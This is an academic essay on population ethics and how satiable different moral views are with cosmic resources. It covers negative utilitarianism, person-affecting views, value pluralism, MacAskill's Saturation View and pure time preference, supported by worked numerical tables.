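The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies that killing everyone would be right, since the dead can't suffer. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance. R. N. Smart made the argument in English in 1958, in reply to Karl Popper, who had written that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help and that there is no similar call to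 make a happy person happier. According to Ord, Popper answered that he had meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians have a parallel problem. Their view implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone in a paradise and replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. He finds this more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering, because people already accept some killings that prevent harm, such as putting down an injured animal or shooting an attacker. But these examples are only partly comparable, since most of the people a world destroyer would kill are neither attacking anyone nor in agony.

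Both traditional and negative utilitarians can answer that killing everyone is unlikely to have the best results in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, perhaps in greater numbers. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again, and aliens might settle the stars that humans would otherwise have settled. On the other hand, extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth. Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. He doesn't try to answer people who reject both views because they think killing everyone would be wrong whatever came afterwards.

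The argument is weaker against a suffering-focused view of value that allows other moral rules. A person can believe that an empty world would be better and also that nobody may kill to bring it about. On Benatar's asymmetry, killing people also deprives them of pleasures they would have had, while not having children deprives nobody.

Ord also writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this with a list that includes J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf, who defends a negative principle for choices about population.

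### What these views ask of others

The most demanding request is that nobody settle space. In *The Case Against The Stars*, Peppiatt asks only that people not start irreversible settlement now. Tomasik asks for less still. He expects somebody to settle space whatever he does, so he would let others go ahead in exchange for safeguards against suffering, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations or programs that suffer.

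Safeguards against suffering can prevent as much of it as limiting expansion can. Suppose that people would otherwise settle every star, and that 5% of their resources would produce suffering and the rest happiness. Safeguards that cut the 5% to 1% would prevent four-fifths of the suffering. Leaving four-fifths of the stars empty would prevent just as much, so a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other. Now consider a total utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally and assigns a value of 1 to a future in which all resources produce happiness. For them, the safeguards would raise the value of the future from 0.9 to 0.98, while leaving those stars empty would lower it to 0.18.

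## Person-affecting views and the claims of people who already exist

Someone who gives suffering no special weight may still be content to leave most of the stars empty, because they think nobody loses out if a happy person is never born. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this view in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Philosophers call views like this *person-affecting*.

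Many person-affecting views rest on the claim that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley pairs this with the claim that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If both are true, adding a happy person doesn't by itself improve the world, because it isn't better for that person or anyone else.

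### Whose welfare counts

Versions of the view differ over which people count.

| Version | Whose welfare counts |
|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive now |
| Necessitarianism | People who will exist whatever we choose |
| Actualism | People who do or will exist in the actual world |
| Comparativism | People who exist in both of the outcomes compared |

A baby due next month counts under necessitarianism but not under presentism. The two views differ less about later generations, because ordinary choices change when couples conceive and therefore which children they have. Hardly anyone alive a few centuries from now would have existed regardless of what we do today. Under actualism, people who do settle the galaxies count, but their future happiness gave nobody a reason to create them.

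A broader version counts everyone who would exist in an outcome and treats a good life as a benefit to whoever lives it. It can coincide with total utilitarianism, in which case its returns are linear.

### Dividing the stars among a fixed number of people

If only N people count, the greatest value that resources R can produce is the fixed-population total from earlier, N × u(R/N), where u is each person's wellbeing function. Returns diminish because extra resources can only make the same people richer. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that summing wellbeing and averaging it are equivalent when the population is fixed, so the curve has the same shape for an average utilitarian.

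We can measure resources by energy. Eight billion people use about 2,500 watts each, and we suppose that life would be neither good nor bad at a tenth of that. An equal share of the Sun's output would give each person 2 × 10¹⁴ times the neutral amount. In the table, everyone dying now has a value of 0 and having all 10²² stars has a value of 1, assuming every star is like the Sun. The bounded function uses the η of 1.26 from the happiness surveys.

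| Wellbeing function | One star | Milky Way | Satiation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.02% of all stars |
| Bounded, η = 1.26 | 0.9998 | almost 1 | Less than a ten-billionth of one star |

Under the bounded function, people reach 90% of the greatest possible value with about 700 times the energy they use today. Under the logarithmic function, they need nearly 5 million galaxies, still a tiny share of the 20 billion within reach. The logarithmic function also implies that a 40% chance of the whole universe, with death otherwise, is better than a guaranteed share of one star. Few people would agree, so the bounded function is probably closer to what people want from consumption.

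### Long lives, fast minds and copies

Resources could buy existing people longer lives as well as more consumption. Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If value is proportional to years lived, the longer life is worth 35 times as much, and a gamble between it and immediate death is better than the remaining 40 years even if the risk of death is nearly 97%.

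Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also tries a concave function with a curvature of 0.26, in which value is proportional to the number of years raised to the power 0.74. The 1,400 years are then worth 14 times as much as the 40, and the acceptable risk falls only to about 93%. This function isn't satiable in years, since getting 90% of the value of the longest possible life takes 87% of its length.

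However, people could live very long lives without using many stars. If everyone alive today lived for the Sun's remaining five billion years and used energy at today's rate, they would need one part in 20 trillion of its output, so the Sun's lifetime would limit them long before its energy did.

Returns become linear if people can store energy and outlive the stars. Let E be the usable energy in a star and p the power each person needs. With R stars, N people can each live for R × E/(N × p), for a total of R × E/p. This total doesn't depend on N, and value is proportional to R, as it is for a total utilitarian. Returns would level off only because of the equipment's lifespan or some physical limit on storage.

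People could also fit more life into the same time by thinking faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that minds running on computers could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans. Doubling the speed would take about twice as much hardware at first, and more near the limits of technology. They point out that faster thinking matters especially for person-affecting views, because people who already exist could have the extra subjective years.

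But running people faster wouldn't use all the resources in the cosmos either. Suppose that a star can power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. Eight billion people could then all run a million times faster on less than a billionth of one star. To use more, they would have to enlarge their minds or run many copies of themselves at once. Shulman and Bostrom note that a copy might be a new person or the same person running twice. On a person-affecting view, copying adds nothing if the copy is a new person, but if it is the same person, each further star adds as much value as the last.

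A life of a billion years raises a similar doubt, because the person at the end may have little in common with the person at the start. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) discusses the idea that psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, matters rather than identity. Suppose that a person's stake in their own future halves every century. Then even an endless life is worth only about 144 fully connected years to them now, and the first 330 years provide 90% of that value. Bostrom's gamble would then be worth taking only if the risk of death were below about 76%.

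Existing people also care when the benefits arrive. If the good future lasts a billion years, a total utilitarian would accept a delay of about ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A person-affecting utilitarian would accept only a far shorter delay. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 0.8% of humanity a year. If everyone still alive at the end of the wait would gain enormously, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

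### Beings that use resources better than we do

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from resources that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They think digital minds could qualify in many ways, including intense pleasures, easily satisfied preferences and a low cost of living. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

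The online post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds might outweigh humans. One digital mind might be a super-beneficiary, benefiting more than any human could, or a great many ordinary digital minds might outweigh us together. The difference matters when the population is fixed, because a person-affecting view gives no reason to create a trillion new minds for their own sake but does give a reason to let an existing person become a super-beneficiary.

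Once the new minds exist, they count too, so N in the formula rises sharply and people who were far past their satiation point may fall below it. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income that the state pays equally to humans and to rapidly multiplying digital minds. The payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. On a person-affecting view, the harm to existing people is therefore a reason not to create such minds, but that reason is of no use once the minds exist.

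Reserving a small share of resources for existing people could prevent most of the harm to them. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans with giving them 0.01% and the super-beneficiaries the rest, and suggest that ordinary people might find the second policy at least 90% as good. The second policy is 89% as good under the logarithm in the table above and almost 100% as good under the bounded function. If existing people had linear wants, it would be 0.01% as good for them.

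According to *Repugnance and replacement*, many person-affecting views in principle favour killing existing people against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings, even if the victims would have had excellent lives. Presentism and narrow forms of necessitarianism are exceptions, because on these views the replacements' welfare can't make up for the victims' loss.

### Reasons against miserable lives but none for happy ones

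Few people are neutral about creating someone whose life would be unrelenting agony. The *procreation asymmetry* treats creating happy lives as neutral but gives a strong reason not to create lives that are worse than nothing. Unlike Benatar's asymmetry, it counts against creating a life only if that life would be bad overall.

On this view, settling the stars risks a great loss for a limited gain. Suppose settlement would give each of the eight billion people alive today the equivalent of a thousand extra good lifetimes, or eight trillion in total. Suppose it would also create ten billion people around each of 10²² stars, and that one in a trillion of them would have a life as bad as a good life is good. The loss from those 10²⁰ miserable lives would be over ten million times the gain to existing people. If only one star were settled, the expected number of miserable lives would be 0.01,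 and on the bounded function existing people would still get nearly everything they could gain.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a milder asymmetry: we must keep the total welfare of the future from falling below zero, but we have no reason to raise it above zero. Happy lives can then make up for miserable ones, so expansion does no harm as long as happiness predominates. Once total welfare is above zero, returns to resources are flat.

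The strict asymmetry seems to favour an empty world over one in which nearly everyone flourishes and a few people suffer from a terrible disease. A defender could answer that a flourishing life is neither better nor worse than no life, nor exactly as good. If flourishing lives make the two worlds incomparable in this way, the empty one needn't be better, but the inhabited one isn't better either.

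Thomas describes a harder test of neutrality, in which the Earth will vaporise next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless we act. We can ensure humanity survives for a thousand more generations, but only if everyone now alive endures a period of suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. On the most obvious reading of Narveson's slogan, we should accept annihilation. Thomas says people seem to have strongly opposed intuitions about how important it is to avoid extinction.

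### When a choice decides who will exist

Suppose someone can create either Amy, with a barely good life at welfare level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. Creating Amy seems wrong, yet it harms nobody, since Bobby would never exist and Amy could not have had a better life. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*, and it applies to whole societies. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a strict person-affecting view, we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because our policies also change who will be born.

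One response is to give up the narrow claim and accept total utilitarianism, on which Bobby's life is simply better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that this leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Utilitarianism*, John Q (2026) prefers to count existing people and the children who will be born, but not hypothetical extra people. Chris Bertram objected that no clear line separates children who will be born from hypothetical people, since anyone who will be born might not have been. John Q replied that parents should ask whether their family would be happier with the extra child, counting the child equally if it is born and not at all if it isn't. This gives the right answer about Bobby, but only by comparing the happiness of families with different members, which the narrow claim rules out.

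A growing number of philosophers accept that creating Amy is permissible. Thornley argues that they face a harder problem if a third option becomes available.

| Option | Amy's welfare | Bobby's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may leave her at 1 when we could have raised her to 10 and given Bobby a good life as well. If creating both is permissible, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding the option of creating both, which would be wrong to choose, has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

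A defender can say that the new option changes what we owe Amy, because she now has a complaint about being left at 1. Thornley objects that creating Bobby instead does nothing for Amy. The objection is serious, but the defender's reply may still be the best of the three, since what we owe people often depends on what else we could do for them.

Other philosophers hold that we needn't create anyone, but that if we create either Amy or Bobby, it must be Bobby. When the choices come one after another, however, we may create Amy and later decline to create Bobby, which together produce the result that was wrong in a single choice. Thornley objects that right and wrong then depend on irrelevant details, such as whether we pull one lever or two.

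### Rankings that go round in circles

Comparing outcomes only by the welfare of people who exist in both can produce a circle.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 20 | Never exists |
| Y | Never exists | 10 | 20 |
| Z | 20 | Never exists | 10 |

X is better than Y for Ben, Y is better than Z for Cat, and Z is better than X for Ann. So "better than" isn't transitive, and no value function can represent the ranking.

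Defenders can judge all the options together by asking how much worse off each person is than they could have been. Each of the three outcomes leaves one person 10 units short, so all are permissible. But Thornley notes a problem for views that count such shortfalls and give no weight to good lives. Suppose parents could have twins with welfare of 99 and 100, the same twins with 100 and 99, or no children. Either way of having the twins leaves one of them worse off than they could have been, so these views imply that the parents should have no children. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to settle a galaxy, because any division of its resources leaves some settlers with less than another division would have given them.

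Presentism and necessitarianism avoid the circularity because they fix in advance whose welfare counts. The curve N × u(R/N) therefore applies most clearly to these two versions, but they give little or no weight to most future generations.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that weaker versions, such as giving existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, may have wider appeal. Such a view is satiable only if the extra weight is very large. Suppose that benefits to existing people make up a share w of the value of the best feasible future, that one star is enough to provide nearly all of those benefits, and that the rest of the value grows in proportion to the number of stars. If w is 0.9 or more, one star is about enough to reach the satiation point. If w is 0.5, reaching it takes 80% of all stars.

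## Value pluralism and the worth of variety

Someone who gives half their weight to people alive now and half to everyone who could ever live already values two different things. *Value pluralists* hold that several things are good in themselves, such as happiness, knowledge, beauty, justice and wild nature. Pluralists aren't necessarily easier to satisfy than utilitarians, because the shape of their returns to resources depends on how fast each good grows with resources and how the goods combine, as well as on which goods they value.

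### Adding goods together

If the values of different goods simply add up, the good whose returns diminish most slowly dominates at cosmic scale, however little it matters at first. Suppose *a* stars devoted to art are worth 1,000,000 × ln(1 + *a*), *b* stars devoted to happy lives are worth √*b*, and a person divides their stars in the best way. As the total number of stars grows, the share devoted to happy lives approaches 100%.

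| Stars available | Share devoted to happy lives | Share of total value from happy lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10¹¹ (the Milky Way) | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 10²² (all reachable stars) | 99.998% | 99.96% |

This person's satiation point is 81% of all stars, the same as if they cared only about happy lives. But if they owned one star, or even the whole Milky Way, they would seem to care almost only about art.

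### Multiplying goods

Multiplying goods together captures the idea that each is worth little without the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, give two examples of futures that might be well below the best possible. In one, everyone is happy and free, but they are all clones. In the other, they are happy and varied, but they are engineered drones. In their toy model, value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 scored at the 99.9th percentile.

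That model doesn't determine the returns to resources, because no factor can grow past 1. Suppose instead that A and B are amounts of two goods, such as knowledge and happiness, and that value is A^0.5 × B^0.5. If A and B are both 100, value is 100. Doubling A alone raises value to about 141, so each good has diminishing returns on its own, but doubling both raises it to 200. If each star can produce one unit of either good, it is best to use half of R stars for each, and value is then R/2, which is linear in the number of stars.

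Other exponents change the shape. If value is A × B, doubling both goods quadruples it, so returns are convex. If value is A^0.25 × B^0.25, doubling both raises it by only 41%. All three formulas rank futures in the same order when there is no risk, so we can learn which one describes someone's values only from their choices between gambles, not from asking how they would balance knowledge against happiness.

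### Goods that can't grow

More stars cannot produce more of the Earth's own nature or history. Settlers could plant forests elsewhere, but not the forests that evolved here. Suppose this good stays fixed at one unit while R stars produce R units of some other good. The table compares three ways the two goods might depend on each other.

| Value of amounts A and B | If both goods can grow | If A is fixed at 1 | Satiation point if A is fixed |
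|---|---|---|---|
| √(A × B) | R/2 | √R | 81% of all stars |
| A × B/(A + B) | R/4 | R/(R + 1) | 9 stars |
| The smaller of A and B | R/2 | R up to 1, then 1 | 0.9 of a star |

All three views have linear returns if both goods can grow. Holding one good fixed makes returns concave in every row, but the view with the square root remains resource-hungry.

We could test whether someone adds these goods or multiplies them by asking how good a flourishing galaxy would be if its settlers had let the Earth die. If they say it would be nearly as good, they are adding, and returns to the other good keep their own shape. If they say it would be worthless, they are multiplying, but we still don't know how satiable their values are. With the Earth safe, a second star adds 41% as much value as the first under the square root and 33% as much under A × B/(A + B). These answers are close, but the square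 root reaches its satiation point at 81% of all stars and A × B/(A + B) reaches it at nine stars.

### Endless copies of one best life

Variety is a different kind of good, because it depends on how lives compare with one another. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill on a theory he developed with Christian Tarsney, begins by comparing two imagined worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ enormously in personality, interests and accomplishments. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but nearly all standard views imply that Homogeneity is better.

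The argument uses two principles. Under *Pareto*, a world becomes better if someone in it becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. Under *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. Suppose Variety consists of a sailor at level 8, a composer at 9 and a botanist at 10.

1. Raise the sailor and the composer to 10 without changing the kinds of lives they lead. By Pareto, the world is now better.
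2. Replace both with copies of the botanist. Everyone is still at 10, so by Anonymity the world is just as good as after step 1.
3. Three botanists are therefore better than the original three people.

Total, average and critical-level utilitarians all agree with this conclusion. Egalitarians have an extra reason to accept it, because the copies are perfectly equal.

People have never faced a clear choice between variety and wellbeing, since attempts to impose uniformity have usually made lives worse. But if digital minds become possible, a civilisation could search for the mind that gets the most wellbeing from each unit of resources and copy it indefinitely. Standard views recommend doing so, an implication MacAskill calls the *monoculture problem*.

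Anyone who values variety can reject step 2, because two kinds of life have disappeared. MacAskill keeps Anonymity only for worlds that contain the same kinds of lives at the same levels of wellbeing. He also restricts Pareto, because making everyone slightly happier could be a loss if it also made them all alike.

### Whether variety benefits anyone

MacAskill argues for the value of variety mainly by analogy with a single life. Most people offered an extremely long life would probably choose a range of wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if they could never get bored. He also argues that Michelangelo's original *David* was worth more than any replica.

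It is hard to imagine never getting bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's (2026) forum post *The Saturation View*, argued that people who prefer Variety are counting boredom twice, since each person's level of wellbeing already includes any harm from monotony. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, another commenter said that if they had no memory of an amazing experience, they would choose it again over a slightly lesser one.

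Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answered that variety is a fact about the whole pattern of lives, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also reject Pareto. That is right, but it won't persuade people who think only wellbeing matters.

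*The Reified Referent*, a 2026 essay, sharpens Thornley's objection by imagining two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one being has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In a second world, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither being has any reason to prefer either world, but the first is better if variety matters. The essay acknowledges that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's wellbeing either, or the inequality between two sealed rooms, so the objection that a world is "better for no one" may also count against valuing totals and equality. It replies that a sum at least adds up things that somebody feels.

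Someone could also dislike Homogeneity because it would be bad to live in. One of MacAskill's readers suggested that a valuable relationship may require people who differ from each other. If so, the best thing to copy might be a whole community. Endless copies of an improved Earth seem much less objectionable than endless copies of one person.

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends variety as a means of learning. Following John Stuart Mill, who defended "experiments in living", it argues that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, so no theorist can rank possible futures in advance. On this view, a civilisation needs variety for as long as it has something to learn. If it ever had nothing left to learn, this argument would give it no reason to keep variety rather than copy whatever people had found to be best.

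### How the Saturation View works

In the Saturation View, every possible kind of experience is a point on a map, or *landscape*, with similar kinds close together. An experience's *type* includes features such as whether it is awe or contentment, how complex it is, and what it is about, but not how good it is. The value of a world is calculated in four steps.

1. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own point, in proportion to its wellbeing, and less at nearby points. It adds nothing beyond a certain distance.
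2. At each point, a concave *saturation function* turns the total intensity into brightness, which can approach 1 but never exceed it. MacAskill's simplest example turns intensity x into x/(x + 1).
3. The brightness of every point, weighted by how much value that point can hold, adds up to the world's positive value.
4. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and their total is subtracted.

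In symbols, V = ∫C(s)φ(I⁺(s))ds − ∫C(s)φ(I⁻(s))ds. Here s is a point on the map, I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experiences there, φ is the saturation function and C(s) is the most value the point can hold. The total of C over the whole map must be finite, so V has both a ceiling and a floor.

A map with only two types illustrates this. Suppose resources can produce 12 units of wellbeing of type 1, each point can hold a value of at most 1, and the saturation function is x/(x + 1). An experience adds intensity only at its own point if the types are far apart, but also adds half as much at the other point if they are close together.

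| Wellbeing of type 1 and type 2 | Value if the types are far apart | Value if they are close together |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| 6 and 6 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| 6 and 3 | 1.61 | 1.74 |

Devoting half of the resources to type 2 when that half produces only 3 units instead of 6 is worthwhile only if the two types are very different. Trivial differences, such as the colour of a background object, therefore add almost nothing.

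The "6 and 3" row also illustrates why MacAskill thinks variety could be a moral public good. Suppose two groups each control half of the resources and would live best as type 1. If one group switches to type 2, the value of the world rises from 0.92 to 1.61, but that group's wellbeing falls by half, so each group would rather the other switched.

MacAskill thinks two identical blissful lives are nearly twice as good as one, but under this saturation function a second unit of wellbeing at the same point adds only a third as much as the first. He therefore prefers a function that stays almost linear until the number of near-copies is very large, such as x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which is only about one part in 10,000 below a straight line at half the maximum brightness.

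He also prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives. Otherwise, it could be better to give a small benefit to someone with an unusual life than a larger one to someone worse off whose life resembles many others.

To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill assumes that experiences barely worth having can cover only a small part of the map. He argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good version. Lammens called the assumption ad hoc, since barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones. MacAskill also defends it by treating the map as a device for organising moral judgements, so that its shape can depend on which kinds of variety seem worth having. But then the theory can't be an independent reason to reject the Repugnant Conclusion. The assumption also doesn't exclude lives in which great joys and terrible pains almost cancel out, and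 MacAskill accepts that enough of these lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

### Whether a lover of variety is satiable

Extra copies of one life eventually add almost no value, but a civilisation can move on to other types of life. Suppose there are M types, all equally important, all requiring the same resources per life, and too different to affect one another's value. Suppose also that k good lives of a type achieve half of that type's maximum value. If n lives are spread evenly across the types, the world reaches n/(n + kM) of the greatest possible value. This is the same bounded curve as before, with a scale that depends on kM.

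MacAskill suggests that a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of types, so let M be 10²⁴. The earlier estimate that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ human lives comes to 10³⁶ lives per star.

| Lives that half-fill one type | Lives that half-fill the map | Satiation point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10³⁰ | About a hundred-thousandth of a star |
| 1 trillion | 10³⁶ | 9 stars |
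| 10³⁴ | 10⁵⁸ | 82% of all stars |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁶⁰ | 90% of all stars |

The view is practically linear in the last row, which uses MacAskill's illustrative figure for late saturation. If we count experiences instead of lives, and assume that each life contains a billion experiences and that 10³⁶ experiences half-fill a type, the satiation point falls to about a millionth of all stars. Nobody knows how many types there are or how soon copies lose their value, so we can't tell from the theory whether someone who values variety is satiable.

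Even a satiable view that values variety can be fussy. MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and diverse lives would still miss most of the possible value if those lives covered only a small part of the range of possible kinds of life, for example because they all descended from human ways of living. If they covered 1% of that range, the future could never achieve more than 1% of the possible value, however many stars people settled.

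### Distant lives and the need for a ceiling

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on whether similar lives exist elsewhere. Tobias Häberli, in the same forum discussion as Lammens, objected that a deep and happy life could add almost nothing because of people it will never affect, and that we may never find out whether those people exist. MacAskill anticipates this problem in his draft. He replies that each experience covers only a tiny part of the space of possible experiences, so ancient Egyptians and distant aliens don't affect the value of our lives unless their experiences were much like ours. If exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

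Häberli replied that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous numbers, so it is fair to judge the Saturation View by what it implies about them. His point is strongest in comparisons between new and familiar experiences. Suppose the saturation function is x/(x + 1) and one kind of bliss already has an intensity of a million. Any further amount of that bliss adds less than a millionth to the value of the world, while one mild but wholly new pleasure with an intensity of 0.001 adds about a thousandth. If the function levels off later, the same problem arises at higher intensities.

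If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, so nothing we do could add value to the world. MacAskill accepts that this may be our situation. He leans towards using *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinitely small quantities, to measure the intensity with which each kind of experience is realised, so that another happy life would still be an infinitesimal improvement. But any real chance that some kinds of experience are not yet fully realised would outweigh all such improvements, so in practice we should act as if some are not.

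A logarithm would also make copies less valuable, without putting a ceiling on brightness. With ln(1 + x), enough copies of one life are better than any finite collection of varied lives, but matching 100 different lives with a wellbeing of 1 would take about 10³⁰ copies. Filling the reachable universe with 10⁵⁸ copies would be only as good as 193 different lives, so a logarithm discourages monoculture in practice too. MacAskill also supports the ceiling because it avoids fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous goods. He argues that it is less arbitrary than other ceilings because there are only so many kinds of good experience to realise, though this requires the map to be finite or its distant regions to matter less and less.

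### Very bad worlds

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it treats suffering. If suffering saturates as happiness does, a small good can make up for any amount of added agony in a world already full of it. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and it is the same problem described earlier for floors. A LessWrong commenter worried that the view would make factory farming seem less bad, presumably because the animals suffer in such similar ways. If saturation sets in only at astronomical numbers, today's farms are far from that point, but the problem remains in principle.

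If suffering instead adds up without limit, fanaticism returns. A billion galaxies of suffering would then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a minuscule chance of a sufficiently large number of lives slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill leans towards limiting how much both happiness and suffering can count, with a very distant floor. He argues that any view with a floor has a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose there is an even chance that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. Such a view can recommend a plan that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is full of suffering.

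Treating happiness and suffering alike also implies that many different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated, even if the total pain is equal. A forum commenter, JKM, rejected this implication and took it as a reason to doubt that variety matters among good experiences. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that varied torture is worse, and he suggests that the theory could treat all suffering as a single type. Variety would then make a world's happiness better without making its suffering worse.

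## Pure time preference and the demand for distant resources

Nearly all the curves so far give a star settled a billion years from now the same value as one settled next century. Someone with a *pure time preference* cares less about welfare simply because it comes later, so they would value the later star less. Economists express this preference as a yearly rate, δ (delta), and give welfare t years away a weight of e^(−δt). If δ is 1%, a happy life a century from now counts 37% as much as the same life today, and one a thousand years from now counts less than 0.005% as much.

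### Welfare, money and the chance of surviving

People also discount the future for reasons that have nothing to do with pure time preference. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. The *Ramsey rule*, which governments often use to assess public projects, adds the two effects together:

discount rate for money = δ + η × g,

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and η, as before, sets how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls. If η is 1 and growth is 1.6%, someone whose δ is zero still discounts money by 1.6% a year. But this gives a total utilitarian no reason to discount distant stars, because they measure a star by the welfare it supports and not by the money it is worth.

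Another reason to discount distant resources is that nobody may be there to benefit. If civilisation has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, so a star it would reach then has 37% of the expected value it would have if survival were certain. A δ of 0.1% gives the same discount, but here the discount comes from the probability of survival, and the value function doesn't change. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) compares this risk to credit risk in finance and argues that it belongs in the estimate of a project's returns. Someone whose δ is zero has a strong reason to reduce the risk, since that would raise the expected value of the distant future. The risk might also fall once people live around many stars, whereas a constant δ stays the same.

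### How far a discounter's demand reaches

Suppose that settlers leave Earth in all directions at nearly the speed of light, and that each star supports the same flow of welfare from the day they arrive. After t years they have reached every star within t light years. The volume of that sphere grows with t³, so the number of stars they reach each year grows with t². The discounted value of each year's new stars is therefore proportional to

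t² × e^(−δt).

The discounted value of the stars reached each year rises until year 2/δ and then falls towards zero, and the total is finite even for a view that values resources linearly. The share of the total that comes from stars reached by year T is 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = δT, and it reaches 90% when x is about 5.32. The star counts below assume 0.004 stars per cubic light year, roughly the density near the Sun.

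| δ per year | 90% of the value comes from stars reached within | Number of those stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 530 years | 2.5 million |
| 0.5% | 1,060 years | 20 million |
| 0.1% | 5,300 years | 2.5 billion |
| 0 | No limit short of the reachable universe | 90% of all stars |

At a δ of 1%, the satiation point is one in every four quadrillion reachable stars. The 0.1% row is somewhat too high, because the Milky Way is a thin disc and the frontier would run out of stars above and below it. If new stars arrived in proportion to t instead of t², the 5,300 years would become 3,900. Halving the ships' speed would leave the years unchanged but cut the number of stars reached to an eighth. Even a δ of one in a million limits demand to about 5.3 million years of settlement, which is only enough to reach the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours.

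But finite demand can still be large. With δ at 1%, the whole future of settlement is worth about as much as 100,000 stars settled today, so our solar system alone provides only about a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value. A total utilitarian with this δ would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a one-in-50,000 chance of settling the stars and extinction otherwise.

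### The argument over a zero rate

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. He asked how much a nation should save if it counted every generation equally. In his example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. To avoid adding up enjoyment over an endless future, he assumed a greatest possible rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it. A community in his model could therefore give distant people full weight and still reach a point where it had no use for more wealth.

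Some economists think such heavy saving shows that the rate of pure time preference, δ, should be positive. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a small positive rate would still require heavy saving. If a community lives on investments that earn a constant return r, its best saving rate is (1 − δ/r)/η. With r at 5% and η at 1.26, it should save 79% of its income when δ is zero and 63% when δ is 1%. Saving would fall to 20% only if δ were about 3.7%. In a 1992 essay against discounting, Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen preferred to limit directly what any one generation must sacrifice, rather than pretend that later people matter less.

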